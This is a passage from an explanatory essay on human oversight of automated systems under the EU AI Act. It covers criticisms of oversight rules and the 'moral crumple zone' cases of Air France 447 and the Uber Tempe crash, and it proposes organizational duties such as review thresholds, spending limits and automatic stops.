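Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that uses software for hiring therefore couldn't give the job of overseeing it to an intern who isn't allowed to overrule the software.

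Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Having someone who watches the system and can stop it may be enough, so the article is mainly a rule for humans on the loop. The exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can exempt police and border officials if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

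The rule also might not cover the invented claims office, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance but doesn't mention paying claims in general. It usually wouldn't cover an AI agent that writes code or pays suppliers either, because the list depends mostly on what a system is for, not on how much it does by itself.

The obligations haven't taken effect yet. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI covered because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they start on August 2, 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready.

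Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without complying with Article 14. Once the rules apply, a violation can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The risk of a fine can give a company reason to keep an overseer even when errors are too rare or cost too little to justify one.

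### Overseers who can't oversee

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found two problems. First, people are often unable to do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice from the software, overrule good advice, and have trouble telling which is which. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software, because officials can point to a person who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

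Article 14 is open to the first criticism. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much, but being aware of the tendency doesn't cure it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about problems with AI agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning about people who treat oversight as "a panacea" and think they can stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

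Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", focuses more on what happens to the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Public accounts emphasized the pilots' mistakes more than the automation that had left them unprepared.

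In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

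Vasquez could have watched the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But the criminal penalty fell on the person with the least influence over how Uber ran its tests. Filler fears that military operators may similarly take the blame for systems they have no practical way to stop, while senior leaders excuse themselves by saying they knew too little. Command responsibility is meant to prevent this by basing liability on effective control. A law that merely requires a human overseer could encourage this shifting of blame, because the company would always have someone to blame.

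### Duties for the organization

Green would make the institution responsible for showing that oversight works. Before a government agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could review the agency's case before it went ahead. The claims office might have to plant known mistakes among the claims and report how many the reviewers caught. A company whose doctors signed refusals in batches would presumably fail. The test would also protect the reviewers, since poor results would count against the company that had given them too little time.

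DiNapoli similarly argues that, for weapons, talk of a human in the loop draws attention away from decisions people make earlier and encourages officials to add a person without asking what that person can do. He would establish human control in several ways, from a system's development to its use. Filler likewise says that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the commander is responsible instead for the limits he sets beforehand.

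Spending limits are the most familiar version of this for a company. With the better software, which gets 0.1 percent of claims wrong, the office could let the software decide small claims and send large ones to a person. Suppose a mistake costs the full value of the claim and the reviewer still catches half the mistakes. Review is then worth its $5 cost for claims above $10,000. An office that bore only 20 percent of the loss would not choose to review claims below $50,000, so a law could require review above $10,000. The software can also treat one group badly even when its average error rate is low. If it wrongly refused 5 percent of $2,000 claims from people with a rare disease, reviewing those claims would prevent an average of $50 of harm per claim, ten times the cost of review.

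Automatic stops limit the damage from mistakes nobody foresees. The office's software, for example, might stop issuing refusals if it suddenly refused twice as many claims as usual. The market access rule for stockbrokers combines automatic limits with a yearly certificate from the chief executive, which makes her a little like the captain, answerable for a system that acts while she is asleep.

Firms can reduce these duties to paperwork as easily as they can individual approvals. Knight Capital was subject to the market access rule when its software ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC later found that its chief executive had signed a defective certificate. Inspectors would have to test the limits and stops, much as Green wants agencies to test their overseers.

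They also protect fewer jobs than a rule requiring a person to approve every decision. An office that reviewed only its largest and most doubtful claims might need two reviewers where it once had twenty. Customers could be better protected than before if the limits were in the right places, but most claims would never reach a person unless the customer asked.
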